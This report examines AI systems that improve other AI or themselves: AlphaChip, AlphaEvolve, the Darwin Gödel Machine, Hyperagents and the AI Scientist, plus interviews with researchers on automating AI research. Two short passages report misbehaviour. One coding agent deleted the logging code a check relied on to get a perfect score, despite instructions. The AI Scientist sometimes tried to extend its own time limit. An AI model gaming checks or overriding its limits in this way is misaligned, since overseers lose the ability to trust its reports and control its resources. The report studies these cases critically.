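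The paper compares AlphaChip with human designers on five blocks. In all five, AlphaChip's slowest signal missed its deadline by less. But the human layouts had less total lateness across all signals in three of the five. AlphaChip made one block 16% smaller, and in the other four the areas differed by less than 1%. Mirhoseini and colleagues called their layouts "superior or comparable" to human ones, which fits these figures better than Google's later term, "superhuman".

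The learning algorithm AlphaChip has helped design Google's AI chips, called TPUs, since 2020. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) count 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the later Trillium. The Nature paper predicted a "symbiotic relationship" between AI and chips, though in the paper's experiments AlphaChip itself ran on Nvidia GPUs.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

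Chip-design specialists soon questioned whether AlphaChip was better than existing methods. Markov (2023) concluded that it did worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing is a decades-old search method that makes random changes to a layout. It keeps changes that improve the layout's score and accepts some that worsen it, but fewer as the search goes on.

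The most thorough outside test comes from Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. In the first version of their study, too, simulated annealing and human experts did better than Google's method. Goldie and colleagues replied that this was not a fair test, for several reasons:

- Cheng and colleagues had not pre-trained the system, which took away its main advantage.
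- They had used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, and 8 GPUs instead of 16.
- They had stopped training too early on several blocks.
- Their test chips used older manufacturing technology, with features of 45 and 12 nanometers, whereas Google's were below 7.

The first point matters most, and Goldie and colleagues compare it to judging AlphaGo by a version that has never seen a game of Go. They also say that AlphaChip beat two leading commercial programs in a blind test inside Google in 2020, by 13 blocks to 4 against one and 15 to 1 against the other, with a few ties. Licensing terms prevent them from publishing that comparison.

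*Nature* had meanwhile attached an editor's note to the paper in September 2023 and started a second review. According to Goldie and colleagues, the journal found in April 2024 that "there is little that actually needs correcting". It removed the note in September 2024 and published an addendum to the paper. Google released a pre-trained version of the system the same day, according to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*. Markov was not persuaded, and told *Communications of the ACM* that AlphaChip was still slower than annealing and no better.

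The release made a fairer test possible, and by November 2025 Cheng and colleagues had repeated their study with Google's pre-trained model, 256 collecting processes, twice the suggested number of training rounds, and test chips at 7 nanometers. They kept to 8 GPUs because Google's researchers had recommended that setup and written that extra collecting processes only make training faster. Simulated annealing and human experts still did better, with far fewer resources. Cheng and colleagues also quote a 2022 document from Google's code repository, according to which training from scratch gave results "comparable or better" than those in the paper. This finding is hard to reconcile with the claim that a test without pre-training was worthless.

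Both sides have something at stake. Kahng was the senior author of RePlAce, one of the programs that the Nature paper claimed to beat. Goldie and colleagues, who were defending their own method, point out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and that he did not disclose that he had co-written one of the two studies he relied on. But Cheng and colleagues have published their test cases and scripts, and they report that Google's code and data were still not fully available in November 2025. On the public evidence, the critics have the stronger case about how AlphaChip compares with older methods.

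This doesn't show that the layouts in Google's chips were bad. Outsiders can't test the method on Google's private designs, and Cheng and colleagues left out a newer option in the software, which combines reinforcement learning with another placement method, because they wanted to test the original claim. Google's engineers may well have had good results with the method, but it's unclear how much of the benefit came from the learning and whether an ordinary search would have done as well. A 2026 paper, *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, credits AlphaChip with being the first to treat placement as a reinforcement learning problem but criticizes how inefficiently it learns. The paper's title suggests that the method had not yet matched the experts.

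### Ricursive Intelligence

Mirhoseini and Goldie launched Ricursive Intelligence in late 2025 to automate much more of chip design. In January 2026 it raised $300 million at a $4 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ricursive Intelligence nabs $300M to speed up chip design with AI* (2026). Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised the company, lists Nvidia's venture arm among the investors. An earlier $35 million brought the total to $335 million, raised while the company had fewer than ten employees, according to Peddie's *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*. With the company still so small, investors were paying for AlphaChip's record and the plan.

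The first two phases of the plan Hutson reported are a business in design software and services, first helping human designers and then serving companies without them. Only the third phase, in which AI designs the chips that train better AI, is recursive self-improvement.

By late 2026 Ricursive Intelligence had released a language model with downloadable weights. *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* reports that it scored 80.52 on TerminalBench 2.1, a test of coding agents. The best earlier American model with downloadable weights, Reflection's Beam, scored 80.1 and is almost eight times as large. Developing and training Ripple cost $32 million. A private variant runs Ricursive's chip-design platform, and the company presents the release as the beginning of "closing the loop between models and the hardware that fuels them".

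This is good evidence that a small company can build a strong coding model cheaply. It is much weaker evidence about chips, because the announcement gives no example of a chip the platform has designed and no figure for how long a design takes. Ricursive also fitted Ripple's architecture to Nvidia's existing hardware, whereas in the third phase it would have to design the hardware as well.

Getting the data for that may be difficult. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (roughly "The new closed loop of RSI", 2026), a Chinese overview of AI in chip design, says that chip companies hold most real chip designs. It puts Ricursive among the start-ups that want to deliver complete designs or chips. Established companies may see these start-ups as competitors and refuse to share data with them. A language model can learn to code from vast amounts of public code, but far fewer modern chip designs are public.

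### Designing a chip and making one

Mirhoseini forecasts that designing a chip will take days, compared with one or two years now. The present figure is about right for many chips. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* gives 12 to 24 months for older manufacturing processes and 18 to 36 months for the most advanced. Sequoia has invested in Ricursive, so it has some reason to stress how slow chip design is now.

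Chip design times seem to be falling. Huxiu reports that AI is cutting the typical design cycle of 18 to 24 months to less than a year. Its main example is Jalapeño, which OpenAI developed with the chip company Broadcom to run AI models. The chip reached tape-out, when the designers send the finished design to the factory, in about nine months. It is unclear from one chip how much of the saving came from AI, and Broadcom's experience and existing circuit designs may have helped a lot.

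Speeding up one stage of chip design may do little to shorten the whole schedule. AlphaChip cut floorplanning from months to hours, by Google's account, yet the tape-outs that Goldie and colleagues list for the v5e, v5p and Trillium were 13 months apart, in August 2020, September 2021 and October 2022. Three dates don't prove much, and Google may have had other reasons for that schedule. But engineers also have to decide what a chip should do, describe its circuits in code and check that they work. Ricursive would have to speed up all of these stages to reach its goal.

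Even with faster design, the chip still has to be manufactured. In Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, Mirhoseini and Goldie describe design as the critical bottleneck for AI progress. If they removed it, manufacturing would be the next one. A factory builds up the circuits on silicon wafers layer by layer, then cuts, packages and tests the chips, which takes months for an advanced design. If design took 18 months and manufacturing took six, cutting design to one week would make that stage 78 times faster, but the whole process would still take more than six months, making it only about four times faster. If the first chips had a serious fault, the factory would have to make another batch.

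Even if chip design were instant, each round of Ricursive's third phase would therefore take months, not counting the time to install the chips and train a model on them. Hardware would probably limit the pace of any self-improving process.

Cheaper chip design could matter more than faster design. Sequoia estimates that designing a 5-nanometer chip costs $450–500 million, of which 50–70% pays for human labor. Without that labor, the design would cost roughly $135–250 million. More companies could then afford chips built for their own AI models, even if they still had to wait for a factory to make them.

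## AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the AI Scientist, 2024 to 2026

The architecture searches of the late 2010s could only combine parts from a list that people had drawn up, but a language model that writes code can propose nearly any change a programmer could type. Three well-known systems use this ability. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, improves programs that people give it. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), from the University of British Columbia and the Tokyo company Sakana AI, rewrites its own code. The AI Scientist, from the same two groups and others, does machine-learning research and writes papers about it.

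People and software divide the improvement loop differently in each system.

| Step | AlphaEvolve | Darwin Gödel Machine | AI Scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | The user | The researchers | Researchers give a broad topic, and the system picks the question |
| Define success | The user writes a scoring program | The researchers pick a coding test | Mostly the system |
| Propose a change | Language models | An agent from the archive | Language models |
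| Test it | The scoring program | The coding test | The system writes and runs experiments |
| Decide whether to keep it | Software during the search, engineers before real use | Software | Software during the research, people when choosing papers to submit |

The second row matters a great deal, because a search can only improve what its test measures.

### How AlphaEvolve works

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system works. The user marks the parts of a program that AlphaEvolve may change. The starting program has to run, but it can be as crude as a one-line function that always returns the same number. AlphaEvolve then repeats, thousands of times, its cycle of picking, changing, scoring and storing programs. In each round, software picks one parent program and a few others as inspiration. It builds a prompt from them, their scores and any background the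 user supplied, such as equations or a research paper. A language model returns edits, each quoting a passage of the parent's code and giving a replacement.

AlphaEvolve uses two models to write edits. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast and generates most of the ideas, while the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro generates fewer but better ones. The system runs easy tests on each new program first, and only programs that do well go on to tests that need more computing. Fully scoring one program can take about 100 hours of computing, which the system spreads over many machines.

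AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, changed one function of at most 20 lines, needed millions of replies from a language model, and gained nothing from a larger model. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of replies, and works better with better models. Novikov and colleagues got worse results when they used only a small model, or when they started every edit from the original program instead of building on earlier successes. A better Gemini therefore makes AlphaEvolve better, and the process would be recursive if AlphaEvolve also made Gemini better.

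AlphaEvolve also improves a small part of its own procedure. A language model suggests instructions to include in the prompts, and these instructions evolve in a second database alongside the programs. Turning this off made the search for matrix algorithms less successful. But the rest of the procedure, including how AlphaEvolve chooses programs from its database, stays as its designers wrote it.

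### What AlphaEvolve found

The data-center result is a short formula. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if half its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule that ranks machines for each new job. If c is the job's processor needs divided by the machine's free processors, and m is the same ratio for memory, the rule is

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the machine with the highest score gets the job. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 10 processors and 10 gigabytes free has c = 0.2 and m = 0.8 and scores −5.25. The job goes to the first machine. On the second it would have left eight processors free with only 2 gigabytes between them.

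Google's engineers tested the rule in a simulator and then on recent workloads that the search had not seen, before they introduced it everywhere. It recovers 0.7% of compute. Google chose the rule over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning because the rule performed better and engineers could read and debug it.

The result closest to recursive self-improvement concerns a kernel, a small program that performs one basic operation on a chip. To multiply large matrices, a chip cuts them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the hardware and the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve wrote a new rule for choosing tile sizes, using half of a collection of real matrix shapes for the search and the other half to check the result. The kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the experts' rule, and this cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Novikov and colleagues say the search took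 days instead of several months of engineering. Google DeepMind claimed a smaller saving in its announcement, from weeks to days.

Novikov and colleagues note that ordinary design software, used at a later stage, independently found the same simplification of the chip circuit. The finished chip would probably have had the saving anyway.

In a fourth project, AlphaEvolve modified code that a compiler had already optimized and that people rarely edit. For one heavily used model, it achieved a 32% speedup in attention, the operation a language model uses to relate the words in a text to one another. Human experts then confirmed that the new code was correct for all inputs.

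AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications. The school method needs 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve began with a standard optimization program and improved it through 15 successive changes, and the improved program found the 48-multiplication method.

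*About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* points to a method from 1970 that uses even fewer multiplications, 46. But it works only if the entries can be multiplied in either order with the same result, which is true of numbers but not of matrices. A method without that restriction can treat a huge matrix as a 4×4 arrangement of blocks, each block as another 4×4 arrangement, and so on. Each level then takes 48 multiplications instead of the previous record's 49, about 2% fewer. AlphaEvolve's method also needed complex numbers, and multiplying two of those takes several ordinary multiplications, but other researchers have since found a version with 48 that doesn't need them. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* sets 47 as the next challenge.

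The 23% speedup behind Gemini's faster training came from dividing matrices into better tiles, not from this discovery. The multiplications themselves stayed the same.

AlphaEvolve also worked on a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, matching the best known answer about 75% of the time and beating it about 20% of the time. Many of the gains were tiny. On one problem posed by Paul Erdős, it lowered the record from 0.380927 to 0.380924 (both rounded), a change of less than a thousandth of a percent.

 

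AlphaEvolve became a regular tool at Google over the following year. Google DeepMind said in May 2026 that engineers use it to design the next generation of AI chips, and that in two days it found better rules for what to keep in a chip's fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months. Outside users report larger gains than Google got with Gemini, whose code had less room for improvement because experts had already spent years tuning it. The payments company Klarna reports doubling the training speed of one of its largest models, and the software company Schrödinger reports making the training and use of its chemistry models about four times faster. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a limited release to Google's cloud customers in December 2025, and the general release followed in July 2026.

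### What a 1% saving adds to the next round

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so faster training of Gemini helps produce the next AlphaEvolve. This is recursive, but its effect is easy to overestimate.

Suppose training a new Gemini takes 100 days. The better kernel saves one day, so the same chips can do 1/0.99 = 1.0101 times as much training in a year. Suppose also, generously, that AlphaEvolve's discoveries grow in proportion to compute. If the next round would have saved another 1% anyway, it now saves about 1.01%. The first gain has added 0.01 percentage points to the second, a hundredth of its own size:

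1% + 0.01% + 0.0001% + … ≈ 1.0101%

In Yudkowsky's terms, k is about 0.01. AlphaEvolve could go on finding improvements, but each would contribute almost nothing to finding the next. If training time fell by a steady 1% every six months, halving it would take 69 rounds, or more than 34 years.

Speeding up the kernel further could save at most about another 4% of training time. If making it 23% faster saves 1%, the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of training time to begin with.

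Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say that the feedback loops for improving the next AlphaEvolve take months. They also suggest strengthening the feedback loop by training the next Gemini on the solutions AlphaEvolve has found, so that the model could produce similar ones without the long search. That would improve the model's ability as well as its training speed. The calculation above also leaves out the time AlphaEvolve saves engineers, which may be worth more than the 1% if they spend it on larger improvements.

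### An agent that rewrites its own code

Whereas AlphaEvolve uses one program to improve another, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a coding agent improves itself. The system starts with one simple agent, which has a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The agent can change its own tools, instructions and way of working, but the language model's weights stay fixed.

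The DGM keeps an archive of agents. In each round it picks a parent, with a probability roughly proportional to

test score / (1 + number of children)

An agent that scores 50% and has nine children gets a weight of 0.05, while one that scores 30% and has one child gets 0.15, so the weaker but less explored agent is three times as likely to be picked as the parent. A language model then reviews the parent's records from the coding test, diagnoses what went wrong and proposes one new feature. The parent adds that feature to a copy of its own code, and the copy becomes a new agent.

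The new agent first tries 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. Better agents go on to larger sets of up to 200 tasks.

Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 80 rounds on each of two tests. SWE-bench uses real problems from software projects, and Polyglot uses programming exercises in several languages. On SWE-bench the first agent scored 20.0% and the best later one 50.0%. On the full Polyglot test the first agent scored 14.2% and the best later one 30.7%. Models have become much stronger since, so the improvement matters more than the scores.

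Most of the changes were sensible engineering. The first agent could only view and replace whole files, while its descendants could view selected lines and replace short passages. Later agents made several attempts at a task and used a language model to pick the best one. These changes also helped models that the DGM had not used during the run. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, the first agent scored 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%. With o3-mini the gain was smaller, from 23.0% to 33.0%.

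The headline scores are probably a little too high. The DGM chose its best agent using the same tasks that measured it, and the highest of many noisy scores is likely to be partly luck. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, but 30.7% on the full test. Transfer between the tests gives a better idea of how general the improvement was. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, close to the 30.7% of the agent evolved there. Transfer in the other direction was weaker, as the agent evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%.

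### Did the agents get better at improving themselves?

To find out which parts of the DGM mattered, Zhang and colleagues tested two versions, each with one part removed. The full DGM beat both versions on each of the two tests. In the first version, the original agent made all the changes, so the better agents it produced never made improvements themselves, and gains levelled off early. The second version had no archive, so each new agent had to build on the latest working one, and a single bad change made later improvements harder.

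The first comparison is evidence of recursion, since letting improved agents make the changes led to better results than leaving the work to the original agent. The language model stays fixed, though, as do the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Zhang and colleagues would like a later version to rewrite the training program of its own language model, but they left that out because training one takes so much compute.

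The process was also slow and expensive. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, or $275 for each of the 80 new agents. That is cheap compared with an engineering team's salaries, but the run's best agent only matched the best publicly available human-designed agents and performed worse than the best commercial ones.

In a side experiment, the researchers asked the DGM to reduce how often coding agents claimed to have run a tool that they had never run. Their check looked for markers that appeared in the records whenever an agent used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the check could no longer detect false claims. The researchers discovered this by reading the code, since the archive kept every change.

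The DGM also assumes, as Zhang and colleagues state, that an agent that scores better on coding tests is better at rewriting itself. This is plausible because both tasks are programming, but an agent can be good at one and mediocre at the other. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that tries to measure an agent's ability to improve itself more directly. It rates an agent by its clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants, so an agent with a modest score can still be a good parent if its descendants do well.

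### Letting the system edit its improvement procedure

The DGM relies on an agent getting better at editing its own code as it gets better at its task. This doesn't hold outside programming, for example when the task is writing poems. The step that sets what each DGM agent should improve is also fixed and written for coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes that step editable as well.

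A hyperagent is one program with two parts. The task agent does the job, and the meta agent changes the program, including itself. The archive works as it does in the DGM. On the Polyglot coding benchmark, the hyperagent's score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as good a result as the DGM's, even though nobody had designed the hyperagent for coding.

The researchers also gave it two tasks that aren't coding tests. It had to predict whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper, and write the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The scores below are medians over five runs, and a perfect score for paper review is 1.

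| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Earlier hand-built solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates the improvement, because the first agent scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format. If acceptances and rejections were equally common, random guesses in the right format would get about half the papers right, so the real improvement is closer to 0.2. The lead over the DGM adapted by hand isn't statistically significant in either job, but the system reached the same level without anyone adapting it.

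A further experiment tested the ability to improve by itself. The researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards and gave them a new job, grading solutions to Mathematical Olympiad problems. They froze the meta agent, let it produce 50 new task agents, and measured

improvement = score of the best new agent − score of the starting agent

The original meta agent achieved a median improvement of 0.0, as did agents from the hand-adapted DGM, while the evolved hyperagents achieved 0.630. Transferring only the evolved meta agent gave an improvement of 0.620, and transferring only the task agent gave 0.100. The meta agent, which makes the improvements, had therefore become better at making them, even on a task that was new to it. No other system in this section offers such direct evidence that a machine has learned to improve things.

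Part of the 0.630 came from fixing the format, which had again caused the starting agents to score zero. The advantage also shrank with time. When the researchers let the whole system run for 200 rounds, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and hyperagents that started from nothing reached 0.610, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The earlier experience gave the transferred hyperagents a head start, but there was little sign that it raised their final score.

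The system wrote itself a tool for comparing scores across generations and a memory for its conclusions. In one entry it noted that the latest version accepted 94% of papers because an earlier correction had gone too far, and in another it set out how to fix this. Keeping such records helps a lot, but any competent engineer would have done so from the first day. The researchers had deliberately started with a very bare program, which is easier to improve.

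People still chose the tasks and the scoring, and in the main experiments they also chose the rules for picking parents. The language models stayed frozen. Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

### The AI Scientist

AlphaEvolve and the DGM need someone to write or choose a test, but the AI Scientist works on research questions that have no ready-made test. It goes through four phases. First, a language model builds a collection of possible research directions and turns them into ideas for experiments. Then the system writes the code, runs the experiments and plots the results. After that it writes the paper, and finally another program reviews it.

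The first version of the AI Scientist, from August 2024, needed people to give it a working program, such as one that trains a small language model, which it then varied, according to Sakana AI. The second version no longer needs such templates, according to *The AI Scientist-v2*. It explores experiments as a tree in which each branch is a different version of the code. It tries to repair branches that crash and extends those with promising results, while a separate agent manages the process.

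The automated reviewer is the weak point, because it has to stand in for the exact scores that AlphaEvolve gets from its tests. Scripps AI Enablement's *AI Scientist (Sakana)* gives its balanced accuracy in the first version as about 69%. Balanced accuracy is

(share of good papers it accepts + share of bad papers it rejects) / 2

where "good" means that a real conference accepted the paper. A coin toss would score 50%. A reviewer like this is useful for sorting out the worst papers. But if the system wrote hundreds of papers and kept those with the highest scores, many of them would be papers that the reviewer had misjudged.

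For an outside test, the researchers chose three of the papers the system had written and submitted them to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The organizers had agreed to the experiment, and the reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. The workshop accepted one paper, with scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, and rejected the other two. The researchers then withdrew the accepted paper, as planned. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) calls it the first paper written entirely by AI to pass formal peer review.

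The test was easy to pass. According to AcademicJobs' *AI Research Automation*, the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. Even if each of the system's three papers had had only a 30% chance, the probability of at least one acceptance would have been 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. The result shows that the system can write a paper of acceptable workshop quality, but gives little evidence of how often it does so.

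The accepted paper reported that a technique meant to help neural networks combine familiar elements in new ways had not worked. The reviewers wanted a better explanation of why it should have worked. The researchers found mistakes in the system's citations, including one that credited the 1997 LSTM network to a 2016 textbook. They also judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

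Beel and colleagues independently tested the first version of the AI Scientist and found that 42% of its experiments failed because of coding errors, according to TraeAI's *AI Scientist v2*. That figure may be out of date. The first version had also shown the same tendency as the DGM agent that removed its markers. When an experiment ran past the time limit, the system sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making its code faster.

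*Nature* published the full account of the AI Scientist in March 2026. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada et al., 2026) warns that such systems could overwhelm peer review and fill the scientific literature with noise. Scripps AI Enablement notes that, according to the *Nature* paper, the quality of the papers the system produces rises with the ability of its underlying language model. The AI Scientist should therefore improve as better models are released.

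The AI Scientist does machine-learning research, so in principle it could discover something that improves the next language model, but so far it has contributed little. The accepted paper reported a technique that didn't help, and the system made no use of the result. The AI Scientist automates more steps of the loop than the other systems in this section, but its output contributes the least to the next round.

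### Open-ended search and many agents

The computer scientist Jeff Clune, who helped create the DGM, the hyperagents and the AI Scientist, thinks open-ended search is the way to self-improving AI. Such a search has no final goal. It keeps whatever is new and interesting, because something that looks useless now may later lead to something important.

In the DGM's best run on SWE-bench, at rounds 4 and 56, ancestors of the eventual winner scored worse than their parents. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded them and everything that came from them. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), Clune compares the process to science, where researchers look at the data from one experiment and then choose the next.

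The experiments partly support him. Without an archive, both the DGM and the hyperagents did much worse. But in those versions, each new working agent replaced the last, whether or not it was better. An ordinary engineer would keep the best version so far and return to it after a failure. Because the versions without an archive couldn't do this, their worse results are only weak evidence that an archive full of mediocre agents is worth having.

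These systems are also less open-ended than Clune's ideal, because people chose all their tasks. An open-ended system would invent new tasks as it mastered the old ones, and it would need a way to check its results. "The real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification," Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis at Stanford on self-improving AI, told Schlak. Yang argues that if an AI system can't distinguish good results from bad ones, the process may stop after the first round. The evidence from these systems supports his view. AlphaEvolve, which had exact tests, produced results that Google uses every day, while the AI Scientist, whose reviewer is often wrong, produced one workshop paper.

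Clune's answer is partly to add more agents. In UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), he imagines "entire scientific communities of AI agents" that build on their own earlier discoveries, as human scientists do. Communities of scientists catch errors that individuals miss, partly because their members have different training, methods and interests, and partly because rivals enjoy proving one another wrong. A thousand copies of one language model may all miss the same mistake, so a community of agents would need real variety to have the same advantage.

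Clune puts the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. He has a stake in the outcome as a co-founder of Recursive Superintelligence, which raised more than $650 million within a few months to build AI that poses and solves its own research questions.

In Hutson's article, the AI researcher David Krueger pictures many kinds of artificial agents. This is already closer to the facts than Good's single machine that designs its own successor. Gemini writes AlphaEvolve's edits, and AlphaEvolve speeds up Gemini's training. The DGM's agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and got better when the researchers switched to a newer one. Among such systems, one system's gains could speed up the others even if none could improve itself alone, and nobody would find this feedback loop by examining any single system.

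## The interviews with 25 AI researchers, August and September 2025

Krueger is also a co-author of *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), the study behind the "survey" of 25 AI researchers that Hutson cites. Severin Field interviewed each researcher for 40 to 60 minutes instead of giving them a fixed list of answers to choose from, and the three co-authors posted the study in March 2026. In its best-known result, 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

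### Who took part and what they heard

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed. They found seven of the 25 by searching Google Scholar for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and eight through conference workshops, including one on models that improve themselves without human supervision. The other ten came through referrals and through contacts from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers that also paid for the study.

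Seven participants worked at frontier AI companies, which Field and colleagues define as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Four used to work at one of these companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Field and colleagues call them all "leading researchers", which slightly overstates the standing of the five PhD students.

Field defined each important term for participants when it first came up. An intelligence explosion meant AI developing more advanced AI, which would do the same "faster and better than the last time", so that capabilities grew exponentially and the process eventually needed no people. The definition in the interview script is slightly different and includes the phrase "explosive growth in AI capabilities beyond our comprehension". Exponential growth can be slow, as in a savings account, so a careful skeptic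 might accept the first definition and reject the second.

The other main term was ASARA, short for AI Systems for AI R&D Automation. The acronym comes from Daniel Eth, who used it for systems that could replace any remote R&D worker at a leading AI company. Field and colleagues broadened the definition to systems that "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models, because they didn't want to lead participants toward one scenario. AlphaEvolve, which had cut Gemini's training time by 1%, arguably met the broader definition already. Participants who told Field they were worried about ASARA could therefore have meant anything from better coding tools to a laboratory with no human staff.

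Field then read the transcripts for recurring ideas and counted how many transcripts contained each one. Nobody repeated this independently, so it is unclear how often a second reader would have agreed. If six transcripts contain a concern, the count doesn't show whether the other 19 people rejected it or never discussed it. For the figures, which sort participants by their position on a question, the team gave Claude one anonymized transcript at a time and had it choose a category and quote the supporting passages.

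### Why 20 of 25 were worried

Most participants had broad worries rather than one particular disaster in mind. In 18 transcripts, they worried that automated AI research would make every other AI risk worse. Participant 25, a researcher at a nonprofit, said, "It just speeds up other threat models." In 17, they worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or regulate it. Concentration of power came up in only six, although Field and colleagues name it in their abstract as one of the two most frequent concerns. In another six, participants feared that people, including AI researchers, would lose their jobs or their relevance.

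The 20 of 25 result is very weak evidence of how many AI researchers in general share this view. Even if Field had drawn 25 names at random, the result would be compatible with a true share of about 60% to 90%. The sample wasn't random, as Field and colleagues acknowledge, and people who had written about self-improvement or had contacts in AI safety were more likely to be invited. Of the 182 people invited, 157 didn't take part, so the share of all invitees who have the concern could be anywhere from 11%, if none of the 157 share it, to 97%, if all of them do. The true share is presumably well inside that range, but the interviews don't narrow it down.

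Krueger's role may also have influenced participants' answers, though that wouldn't make them less sincere. Krueger campaigns for a pause in AI development, and Field told participants at the start of each interview that Krueger was supervising the research. Hutson's article quotes Krueger on the findings, so readers should know that Krueger helped produce them and already had a firm view of what should follow.

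Measuring how common a worry is takes far more than 25 people. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* Existential threat was not the main answer to their open question, "What worries you most about AI?", according to UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* This doesn't contradict the interviews, because a person may first name a harm that is already happening and then, after 40 minutes of questions about automated AI research, call that research a severe risk too.

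Opinion may also have shifted since the interviews. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement warning that AI development could accelerate beyond human control, has 1,386 signatories who work at frontier companies. That is many more people than the seven Field interviewed, but only people who agree with a petition sign it.

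Long interviews bring out people's reasons much better than questionnaires do, and two earlier studies had used them for this purpose. Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* covers eight researchers, and Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* covers five. Forethought's interviewers asked those five to imagine that everyone at their company had 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Both studies focused mainly on forecasts and bottlenecks. Field and colleagues also asked about risks, secrecy and regulation.

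### From coding help to autonomous research

Seventeen participants described roughly the same path. First, AI tools speed up researchers but still need their oversight. Then AI handles whole research tasks while people choose the direction. Finally, it runs complete research cycles alone. Participant 1, at a frontier company, thought the step from coding to research was small, because a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D". Participant 12, a professor, expected companies to remove people from the last stage "by all means", because people would slow the research down.

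Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Participant 17, a PhD student, argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which are which. A model trained on all of them will tend to learn what a typical idea looks like. Two participants thought AI could easily produce plenty of ideas and that the bottleneck was rejecting the bad ones. The AI Scientist has this problem because its automated reviewer is unreliable.

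In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) reports that 12 of the 21 participants who clearly addressed the question expected current scaling trends to continue until AI could match the labor of human AI researchers. But 16 of all 25 participants expressed doubt at some point about the "recursive" part, whether the improvements would feed back on themselves. Since 12 and 16 add up to 28, at least three people must have held both views. These views are compatible, because AI could do all the work of an AI researcher and still face diminishing returns. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five.

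Field also asked what evidence would show that rapid acceleration was coming. Several participants pointed to the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. This is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. Participant 1 was waiting for a time horizon of 40 hours and guessed that it was five doublings away. Participant 1 assumed four months per doubling, which would put it in spring 2027. Participant 25 thought it would be most useful to measure directly how much AI speeds up researchers at the frontier companies.

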